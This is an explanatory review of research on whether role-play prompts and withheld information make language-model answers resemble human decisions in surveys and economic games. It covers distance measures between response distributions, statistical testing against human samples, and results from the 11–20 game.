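# Can role-play and withheld information make language-model decisions resemble human decisions?

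## Simulated participants and how models decide without a role

A simulated participant is a language model that answers a survey question or an experimental task in place of a person. Economists and political scientists use simulated participants because they are cheap and can complete in minutes an experiment that would otherwise need weeks of recruitment. They are useful only if their answers resemble human answers, and often they don't. Researchers have two easy remedies: telling the model to answer as a human, and withholding information that a human participant would not have.

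In an experiment published in 2002 by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, one person, the dictator, chose between two ways of splitting money with another person, who had no say. "Left" gave each of them 400 units, while "Right" paid more in total but divided it unevenly. Of the participants, 52% chose Left. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave this game and several like it to four models, a hundred times each, without describing the person choosing. Each model chose fairly consistently. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total, and Llama 3 70B tended to choose whatever paid the dictator most. The models' choices differed from people's even though their training data almost certainly included Charness and Rabin's results.

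The response distribution is the share of answers that each option receives over many people or many runs of a model. The human distribution is the benchmark. A hundred runs of one model all use the same network, so there is no particular reason for their answers to differ the way a hundred people's answers do.

### Prompts, training and temperature

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt, and its wording can change the probabilities a lot. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses that.

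A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant, or instruction-tuned model, by training it further on examples of requests with good replies, and usually also on human ratings. People score the model's replies, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the developers adjust the language model until its replies score well. A reasoning model has further training in working through a problem at length before it answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that reasoning models were close to rational in risky choices, while conversational models were slightly more human-like. Users can get some of the same effect as reasoning training by asking an ordinary model to think step by step.

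Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, then at temperature T the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At a temperature near zero, a model always picks the top-scoring token. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities, but the available settings can still be far too low to turn one repeated answer into a human-looking spread. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. The odds of A over B are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. On some of the paper's tasks the gap was about 14, so odds of 70 to 30 would need a temperature near 17. The highest available setting is 2, which still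 leaves odds of roughly 1,100 to 1. Base models came closer to the requested distribution, though not very close. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.20 as a base model and 0.54 after instruction tuning, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

### The tasks

Most of the evidence comes from a few kinds of task that psychologists and economists have used on people for decades.

In a gamble task, people choose between options such as $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $10. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Both options here have an expected value of $5, so someone who cared only about expected value would be indifferent between them. People depart from expected value in a pattern the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. They avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely and seek it when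 a gain is unlikely, and they do the opposite with losses.

The ultimatum game, like the dictator game above, is a two-player money game. One player has $10 and offers the other a share. If the other player accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, both get nothing. People typically turn down offers they find unfair, even though a player who wanted only money would accept any positive offer.

Framing problems describe the same facts in two ways. People prefer a drug with a 98 percent survival rate to one with a 2 percent mortality rate, an example that Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) use in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*

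Status quo problems present one option as the current arrangement. In a 1988 study, people divided a safety budget between cars and highways and favoured whichever division the researchers described as the existing one. Horton and colleagues repeated the experiment with five models, giving the simulated respondents a range of beliefs about road safety. All five models leaned towards the status quo, but by very different amounts. Horton and colleagues estimated that calling an option the status quo multiplied the odds of picking it by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o.

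### Where the idea came from

The founding papers appeared in 2022 and 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest because the models they used are obsolete. Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent in several American political surveys and had GPT-3 continue it. They called the result a "silicon sample". They also showed human judges short word lists describing Democrats and Republicans. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's.

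Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, moved from surveys to experiments. In their "Turing Experiment", a model simulates a whole sample of participants, whereas in Turing's original test a machine imitates one person. They created different participants by varying the titles and surnames in the prompt. In one of 10,000 pairs for the ultimatum game, Ms. Huang considered a $4 offer from Mr. Wagner. The largest model they tried accepted and rejected offers at close to human rates, while the smaller models' decisions did not depend on the size of the offer. They also found what they named "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated participants answer more accurately than people would. When asked for the melting point of aluminium, most participants simulated by the newer models answered exactly 660 degrees.

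Horton and colleagues introduced an economists' version of the simulated participant, *Homo silicus*, named by analogy with *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. The researcher gives the model preferences, information and a budget, and observes what it does. Horton and colleagues treat the results as closer to theory than to data, and as still needing to be checked against real people.

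Early tests of bias were encouraging and suggested that a model can pick up human biases from human text. Suri and colleagues had ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-3.5, think of a random number and then guess how many books a Memphis bartender owned. Its average guess was 21 when the number was between 10 and 20, and 106 when the number was between 100 and 200. People given nearly the same task averaged 22.5 and 80.5.

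### The default gap

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested newer models against choices13k, a much larger human benchmark. It contains about 13,000 choices between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people, and they used 9,831 of these. They asked models which gamble a person would choose. In separate runs, they asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble, and which one the model itself would choose. They then compared the answers with the choices people had made and with the choices that would maximise expected value.

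| Answers | Correlation with expected-value maximisation | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate answer | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, immediate answer | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The main result is that GPT-4o predicted people would follow expected value much more closely than they did. When it reasoned first, its predictions correlated 0.94 with expected-value maximisation, while people's real choices correlated 0.48. The correlation for GPT-4o was almost the same, 0.93, when the prompt asked for its own choice and mentioned no other person.

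The 0.94 depends on step-by-step prompting. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it followed expected value less closely than people do and predicted their choices no better. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model mostly took probabilities at face value and sometimes ignored them. "Too rational" therefore describes models that reason before answering, while the errors in immediate answers are less consistent.

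The wording of the prompts may also have raised the 0.94 correlation, though it is hard to say by how much. They described the chooser as having "the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that takes this literally will calculate expected values. Describing the chooser to GPT-4o as a man or woman of a particular age did not lower the correlation with expected value, which stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. Describing the chooser as a monkey lowered it to 0.87 and raised the correlation with real human choices to 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles.

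A further experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why simulated answers so often look right to the researchers who read them. Participants in an earlier study had ranked 47 choices between sets of items, such as bags of candy, by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked one particular item. People make such inferences as if the chooser were rational, even though they are not so rational themselves. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings for the candy version correlated 0.97 with the participants' rankings. The model seems to have learned how people expect one another to behave, which differs from how they actually behave. The plausibility of simulated choices is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate.

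Single gambles do not test learning over repeated decisions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people on three many-round tasks, with 120 people per task. The models received the same instructions as the people, plus a record of their own earlier rounds.

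In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards for 80 rounds from four decks without knowing the payoffs. Two decks pay well immediately but lose money over time, and the other two pay modestly but make money over time. All five models scored higher than the people. By the last ten rounds, both groups mostly drew from the good decks, but people used the two good decks about equally while each model preferred one of them, even though their long-run returns were the same.

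The Cambridge Gambling Task shows players ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a coin hidden in one. Players guess the colour of that box and bet between 5 and 95 percent of their points. Naming the majority colour and betting 95 percent every time maximises the expected score. The models nearly always named the majority colour, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 percent whether the split was six to four or nine to one. People bet around 25 percent at six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved. Gemini usually bet under 30 percent and scored below the human participants, and GPT-4o only matched them.

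In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. DeepSeek-R1 performed as well as the people, and four other models performed better. Those four mostly erred by sticking to the old rule, whereas people's errors were more often random.

Li and colleagues recruited their participants at two Chinese universities, and the average age was 19, so the benchmark is narrow. This weakens the comparison of scores more than the comparison of patterns, because bets that hardly change with the odds would be unusual in most groups of people. The team also gave GPT-4o role-play prompts with different ages, genders, ethnicities and attitudes to risk, and the patterns stayed much the same. This test covered one model, with ten runs per variant, so it is weak evidence that roles make little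 difference in general.

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (November 2026) reported that recent language models still gave a narrower range of answers than people. When they changed the difference in pay between two jobs, the models switched abruptly from one job to the other, whereas people had shifted gradually. The direction of the error varies with the task. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviewed fifteen studies of strategic games and found models mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory than people, though the review relies heavily on abstracts.

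### Why the two remedies might work

Both remedies change only the prompt, so anyone with access to a model can try them. A role instruction tells the model to answer as someone, such as a human participant in an experiment. Without one, an instruction-tuned model tends to answer as an assistant, and a good assistant asked about two gambles will recommend the better one. But the training text also records the choices of many other kinds of people. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many response distributions and that the prompt selects among them. If so, a role instruction changes whose answer the model gives.

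A model's next token depends only on its trained weights and the text in front of it. If the prompt leaves out the other player's move, or the outcome of an event that the participant could not foresee, the model cannot take that fact from the prompt. People in experiments decide without such facts, and a model given the same limited material is more likely to make the same mistakes. However, withholding information from the prompt does not remove what the weights already hold. The prompts that Aher and colleagues wrote did not include the melting point of aluminium, but some models' simulated participants still gave it correctly.

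## Comparing simulated decisions with human response distributions

Researchers compare a model's answers with people's answers to find out whether a role instruction or withheld information makes the model more human-like. They collect a human benchmark, run the model on the same task, choose a measure of the difference, and judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Their choices at each step can change the result.

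### Collecting the two sets of answers

The human benchmark should come from people who faced the same task as the model, and ideally their answers should not be in the model's training data. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, in which 52 people in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions. They reported whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose, and how many packs. The models received the same scenarios, with profiles of the respondents.

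A researcher can get a response distribution from a model in three ways: by running it many times and counting the answers, by asking it what percentage of people would choose each option, or by reading off the probabilities of the answer tokens. These methods can give different results. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that stated percentages came several times closer to the human distribution than single answers did. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that stated percentages were closer to human responses than token probabilities were for instruction-tuned models. These results fit the finding by Jang and colleagues that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from. However, a stated percentage is a forecast about a group, so there are no individual simulated participants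 to follow from one question to the next.

Models also refuse some questions or return nonsense, and dropping those runs makes the model look better than it is. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people with 252 combinations of model, temperature, demographic detail and prompt layout. Nearly all combinations gave usable answers almost every time, but the worst gave them for only 21 percent of participants. Cummins argues that refusals should count as part of a model's performance.

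### Distance measures

Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i, and qᵢ the share of the model's answers that fall on it. The simplest measure is total variation:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The total variation distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to move to another option for its distribution to match the human one, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

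JS = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

In the Jensen-Shannon divergence, an option with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is in bits and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Some papers use natural logarithms, which lower the maximum to about 0.69, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

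Neither measure takes account of the order of the options. That is fine for noodle brands, but on a rating scale an answer of 4 is closer to 5 than an answer of 1 is. For ordered answers, let F(x) be the share of people who answer x or lower, and G(x) the same share for the model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two:

KS = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

The Wasserstein distance adds up all the gaps. On a scale with steps of one,

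W = Σₓ |F(x) − G(x)|,

which is the average number of scale points by which the model's answers would have to move.

Entropy describes a single distribution, so researchers calculate it for the people and the model separately:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is zero when every answer is the same and highest when the answers are spread evenly over all the options.

Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the model always answers 3. Both means are 3. The model puts 0.8 too much on the middle answer and 0.2 too little on each of the other four, so total variation is ½(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8. The cumulative shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for people, and 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the model, so the gaps are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The largest gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, 0.4, and the sum of the gaps is the Wasserstein distance, 1.2. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the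 average of the two distributions has 0.6 on the middle answer and 0.1 on each of the others. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from this average is 0.48 bits for people and 0.74 bits for the model, and the mean of the two is 0.61 bits. Entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for people and 0 for the model.

The table adds two other models that are wrong in different ways.

| Answers | Mean | TV | JS (bits) | KS | Wasserstein | Entropy (bits) |
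|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, evenly spread | 3 | – | – | – | – | 2.32 |
| Model that always says 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Model that always says 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Model that says 1 or 5 equally often | 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

A model that always answers 1 and one that always answers 3 have the same total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution, although the first also gets the mean wrong. The last model has lower entropy than people even though its answers are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2 compared with 1.41, because entropy depends on how evenly the answers cover the options, not on how far apart they are. Some researchers therefore also report the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports it alongside three of the distances above.

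Cohen's h measures the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

Cohen's h gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Going from 50 to 60 percent gives an h of 0.20, while going from 5 to 15 percent gives 0.34. Researchers mostly use it to measure the effect of a change in wording. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) repeated the road safety budget problem with people who were talking to a chatbot. When one split of the budget was presented as the existing one, 26 of 51 people chose it, compared with 10 of 73 when the other split was presented as the existing one. Those counts give an h of about 0.83, but the paper reports 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.43 to 1.15.

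Human effects of this kind vary in size between situations. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) includes an experiment on goal framing, in which a message stresses either the benefit of acting or the loss from not acting. An earlier study found an effect size (h) of 0.68. In the chatbot version, h was 0.23 after an easy conversation and 0.57 after a mentally demanding one. A model could match one of these values and miss the other two, so the human benchmark has to come from the situation the model is supposed to simulate.

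A distance also needs something to compare it with. Hu and colleagues divide the model's total variation from the human answers by that of a uniform guess U, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)).

A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than the uniform guess scores 0. When people's responses are spread evenly, as in the example above, the denominator is zero, so Hu and colleagues use its average over the whole dataset. Across 20 datasets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of 45 models, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

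### Five targets

Researchers can design a simulation to match the average human answer, the whole distribution of answers, a treatment effect, the answers of particular individuals, or the way answers change from task to task. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others.

**The average** is the easiest measure to match by accident. The model that always outputs 3 matches it perfectly. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) reports an auction experiment in which simulated sellers earned about as much as human sellers, but their prices varied much less.

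The whole distribution of human answers is harder to match. Moon and colleagues scored the models on all three noodle questions and compared them with simple predictions made from the human data alone. One prediction pools the human answers from all 12 promotions and uses that distribution for every promotion. Another assumes that everyone gives exactly the human average for that promotion. These are some of the results for the number of packs.

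| Prediction | Error in the mean (packs) | Correlation with human means across promotions | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Pooled human distribution | 0.58 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Human average for each promotion | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in the mean of the ten models tested, but three others came closer to the human distribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest and was still more than twice as far from it as the pooled distribution, which ignores the promotions. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly, as Moon and colleagues point out, and the pooled distribution comes from the same answers it is used to predict. On brand choice, where the promotions mattered more, the best models beat every simple prediction.

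A treatment effect is the change in answers when one feature of the task changes. The pooled distribution never changes, so it misses any treatment effect entirely. A model can also get the effect right while getting the percentages wrong. If a new wording raises the share choosing an option from 20 to 50 percent among people and from 40 to 70 percent in the model, the model is 20 points too high both times but gets the 30-point effect exactly right. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) compares this to convenience samples, which consist of people who are easy to recruit. Such samples often differ from the general population yet give similar treatment effects. A researcher who only wants to know which of two wordings works better may therefore be able to use a model whose percentages are wrong.

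A model may infer more from a change than the researcher intended. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and inferred that other things, such as competitors' prices, had also changed. At first, its simulated buyers became more likely to buy as the price rose. People in a randomised experiment may make such inferences too, but there is no reason to expect the same ones.

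**The individual's answer** matters when the model is supposed to stand in for a particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are prompts built from one real person's data to make the model answer as that person would. They measured accuracy by dividing the average absolute error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 scored by the same model with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. In the worked example, the model that always says 3 has an accuracy of 0.70 and random answers have 0.60, although neither uses information about anyone.

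Correlation across people is a stricter test, because a model cannot score well just by predicting the average answer. For the twins it was about 0.20. Some studies instead calculate the correlation across questions for each person, which can be much higher because a model can do well by predicting only which statements are popular. People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, and this limits how accurate a model can be. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which twins were 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. For models that output a probability instead of choosing an answer, researchers can use the Brier score, the squared error of that probability.

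Models can closely match the distribution of a group's answers while predicting individual answers poorly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the percentages that models stated had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.011 to 0.023 from the human distribution. When models in the same study guessed individual answers, they at best tied with simple statistical methods and usually did worse.

**Process match** is agreement between models and people in how their answers change when the task changes. A single treatment effect is some evidence of it, but a fuller test uses several changes, including some that should make no difference. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave models three versions of a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered the same way each time, although one of the rule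 changes had shifted people's choices. Models can also react to changes that people would ignore. Lin cites a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

Even a good process match is evidence only about behaviour. Lin distinguishes simulating people from modelling human thought. Simulation requires answers that remain human-like under such changes, and modelling thought also requires evidence that the model's internal computations resemble those of people.

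Cummins tested whether settings that did well on one measure also did well on others. The 85 people had completed one questionnaire on whether people get what they deserve and another on racial preferences. Settings that reproduced the distribution of responses on one questionnaire were not reliably better at reproducing it on the other. Settings that ranked people more accurately on the questionnaire about getting what they deserve were slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires. Validating a prompt on one target therefore does not validate it for another.

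### The noise in the human sample

The human benchmark is an estimate. If a share p of n people choose an option, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). The benchmark that Gao and colleagues used had 108 people, so a share of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.044. Another 108 people from the same population could easily give 0.25 or 0.35. Distances cannot be negative, so errors in different directions do not cancel out. Two samples from the same population will therefore nearly always be some distance apart, and even a perfect simulation would have a distance above zero.

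To estimate how much distance to expect from chance, Cummins rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, split the human sample at random into two halves 2,000 times, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the halves each time. On the first questionnaire, the average distance between halves was 0.05, and 95 percent of the splits fell between 0.02 and 0.09. The models' average distance from the human sample was 0.19, so chance explains little of their error. On the racial preference questionnaire the gap was smaller, with 0.03 for the human halves and 0.07 for the models.

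The result was different for the correlation between the two questionnaires. The correlation in one half of the people differed from that in the other half by a median of 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the models. With only 85 people, the data could hardly be used to distinguish a good simulation from a bad one on this target. On average, fewer than half of the 252 settings came closer than the human half did, but at least one did in 99.7 percent of the splits, so someone who tried that many prompts and reported only the best would almost always find an apparent success.

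Splitting the sample is also a lenient test, because each half contains only half the people. For an average or a share, the gap between two halves is typically twice as large as the sampling error of the whole sample. Results from very many model runs have almost no sampling noise, so they can differ systematically from people's and still fall within the range of variation between the human halves.

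A model's predictions can match a sample of people better than a second sample does, because the predictions have no sampling noise. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports 1,000 random splits of a human survey. The two halves agreed almost perfectly on which questions had high or low average answers (a correlation of 0.98), but much less on which questions most divided people of different ideologies (0.35). One model's predictions of those divisions correlated 0.47 with a half-sample. A perfect prediction would have reached about √0.35 = 0.59.

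When each person answers several questions, the researcher must keep that person's answers together when splitting or resampling the data. Separating them breaks the links between a person's answers and gives a wrong estimate of the noise in any measure that depends on those links. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) keeps each person's answers together when it compares people with people.

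### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if people and model had the same response distribution. Gao and colleagues compared 108 people with 1,000 runs of each model. For each model, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the human and model answers. They then pooled all 1,108 answers, randomly labelled 108 of them "human" and the rest "model", and recalculated the divergence. They did this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of relabellings in which the divergence was at least as large as the original. It was below 0.001 for all eight models they tested without special prompting.

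In the worked example, the pooled answers from 100 people and 100 runs contain 120 threes and 20 of each other answer. Randomly dividing the pool into two groups of 100 puts about 60 threes in each, and the total variation distance between the groups is usually around 0.1 and hardly ever above 0.2. The observed distance is 0.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The bootstrap is an alternative that gives an uncertainty range for the distance between the human and simulated response distributions. The researcher repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the existing answers and recalculates the distance each time. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) resamples both the human and the simulated answers, because resampling only the simulated ones would ignore the sampling error in the human answers.

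The size of the distance between model and human decisions is usually more informative than the p-value. It can be compared with the distance between two halves of the human sample and with how far simple predictions fall from the human data. A small gap can be statistically significant. If a researcher treats the published human share of 0.3 as exact and compares it with a thousand model runs, a gap of 0.03 is significant, although the human share could easily be off by more than that. If the test includes the sampling error from the 108 people, the gap has to be about 0.09 to be significant. A test with few people will miss substantial differences, so a large p-value does not show that the model matches human decisions.

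### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

Running a simulation more times reduces the noise in the model's answers but not its systematic error. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that repeated simulations of a survey of security experts gave nearly identical distributions, so random variation could not explain why they differed from the experts' answers.

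Running one model a thousand times on one prompt gives a precise estimate of how it responds to that prompt, but a slightly different prompt might give another result. Lin warns that treating runs as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. In a companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Lin recommends counting independent units such as distinct prompts.

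At a temperature of zero, all the variety in a model's answers has to come from differences between prompts. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, each simulated participant had the demographic profile and chat transcript of a real one, so the answers could differ. Cummins tried some settings with a temperature of zero and no demographic information, where all 85 simulated people could give the same answer.

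Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measure a model's quality by how many simulated answers can be used before the confidence interval becomes too narrow to be reliable. In their example, 40 percent of people would answer yes to a question, but the model answers yes 60 percent of the time. Six or fewer simulated answers give a confidence interval too wide to be useful, while 18 or more give a narrow one that excludes the true 40 percent. To choose a number in between, they take similar questions with known human answers and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human result often enough. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret this number as how many human respondents the model is equivalent to. Peng and colleagues made a rougher calculation of the same kind for their digital twins.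 The twins' average answer was typically off by 0.35 human standard deviations, about the error to expect from asking ten people.

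## Telling the model to answer as a human

The simplest role instruction adds a few words to the prompt, such as "you are a human player", without specifying the player's age, income or opinions. The rest of the task stays the same, so any effect must come from how those words change the probabilities of the possible answers.

Telling a model to answer as a human can make it more likely to respond like a study participant instead of giving advice as an assistant. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps its knowledge, its ability to do arithmetic, and its training as an assistant. It therefore treats the instruction as another request to fulfil. At best, it gives the answer it predicts a human would give, based on its training. Liu and colleagues' experiments with gambles indicate that this answer is often too rational.

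A role instruction can also change a model's scores without changing any of its answers. Suppose answer A scores 10 points higher than answer B, and the role instruction halves that gap. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of A over B fall from exp(20), about 485 million to 1, to exp(10), about 22,000 to 1. The model would probably still answer A in all of a thousand runs.

### The 11–20 game

Gao and colleagues tested the role instruction alone on a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

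The game measures how many steps ahead people reason. In level-k theory, a level-0 player does not think about the other player and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20, so asks for 19 and hopes to receive 39. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, which would pay 38. A level-3 player expects 18 and asks for 17, which would pay 37. Each step down costs one more shekel if the guess is wrong. Nobody can ask for 10, so the chain ends at 11, and the best reply to 11 is 20.

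No number is the best reply to itself, so in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, both players have to randomise. Asking for 20 always pays exactly 20, and every other number they use must pay the same on average. Asking for x pays

x + 20 · p(x + 1),

where p(x + 1) is the probability that the other player asks for one more than x. Setting this equal to 20 gives probabilities of 5 percent for 20, 10 percent for 19, 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17 and 25 percent for 16. The remaining 25 percent falls on 15. Asking for 14 or less would pay at most 19 on average, so equilibrium players never do it.

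Among Arad and Rubinstein's 108 players, the most common choice was 17, which is level 3. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Llama 2. They collected the answers between February and April 2024, so the models are now old. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025, but the figures here come from the January 2025 preprint.

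GPT-4 asked for 19 in every session, while only about 12 percent of people did. Always asking for 19 isn't the equilibrium either, since anyone who knew they were playing GPT-4 would ask for 18. Most of the other models also favoured 19 or 20, but GPT-3.5 gave answers at every level, and its answers were more spread out than people's.

Gao and colleagues then told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that they were a "human" or a "rational" player, and separately translated the instructions into three other languages. The table gives the average and standard deviation (SD) of the requests, and their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers (calculated with natural logarithms, so at most 0.69).

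| Prompt | GPT-4 mean | GPT-4 divergence | GPT-3.5 mean (SD) | GPT-3.5 divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no role | 19.00 | 0.50 | 15.51 (2.57) | 0.42 |
| English, human player | 19.00 | 0.50 | 15.27 (0.98) | 0.53 |
| English, rational player | 19.00 | 0.50 | 15.26 (0.73) | 0.53 |
| Chinese, no role | 19.99 | 0.56 | 17.51 (1.70) | 0.38 |
| Spanish, no role | 19.15 | 0.45 | 15.11 (0.67) | 0.62 |
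| German, no role | 19.01 | 0.49 | 18.09 (1.68) | 0.48 |

The human role did not change GPT-4's answers, but it moved GPT-3.5's further from people's, mainly by removing most of their spread. The rational role had almost the same effect on GPT-3.5, which suggests that the word "human" did not cause the change. This similarity between the roles depended on when the test was run. When Gao and colleagues repeated it in October 2024, the human role still narrowed GPT-3.5's answers (an SD of 0.65, compared with 1.66 without a role), but the rational role no longer did (1.78).

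Translation changed the answers more than the roles did, although the rules were the same. In Chinese, GPT-4 almost always asked for 20. Some sentences unrelated to the game also had large effects on small models. Telling Llama 3 8B to take a deep breath and work step by step lowered the divergence between its answers and people's from 0.39 to 0.19, but the difference was still significant. The drop probably doesn't mean that the sentence made the model more human.

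A role instruction is unlikely to fix some of the errors. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, several explanations got the rules wrong. GPT-3.5 described 12, 15 and 16 as each giving the highest possible payoff. Both Claude models sometimes claimed the bonus for asking for one shekel more than the other player, when it goes to the one who asks for one less. Claude 3 Opus also justified asking for 20 as fair, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its training as an assistant. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. GPT-4, for example, said it chose 19 to avoid losses, but it also chose 19 in a version of the game where every number below 20 carried the same cost.

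### Stronger remedies in the same game

Gao and colleagues also tried several remedies beyond assigning a role. They recruited 143 Americans to play the game and gave the models each person's age, gender, race, religion, education, income, and employment and marital status. The models' answers did not become more varied or more human-like.

Showing the models three worked answers had a large effect, mostly because the models copied the examples. Models given examples of 18, 19 and 20 answered near the top of the range, while those given 11, 12 and 13 mostly answered lower down. Gao and colleagues compare this to a demand effect, in which participants work out what the experimenter wants and supply it. Giving GPT-4 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper lowered its divergence from human answers to 0.13, but its answers still differed significantly from people's.

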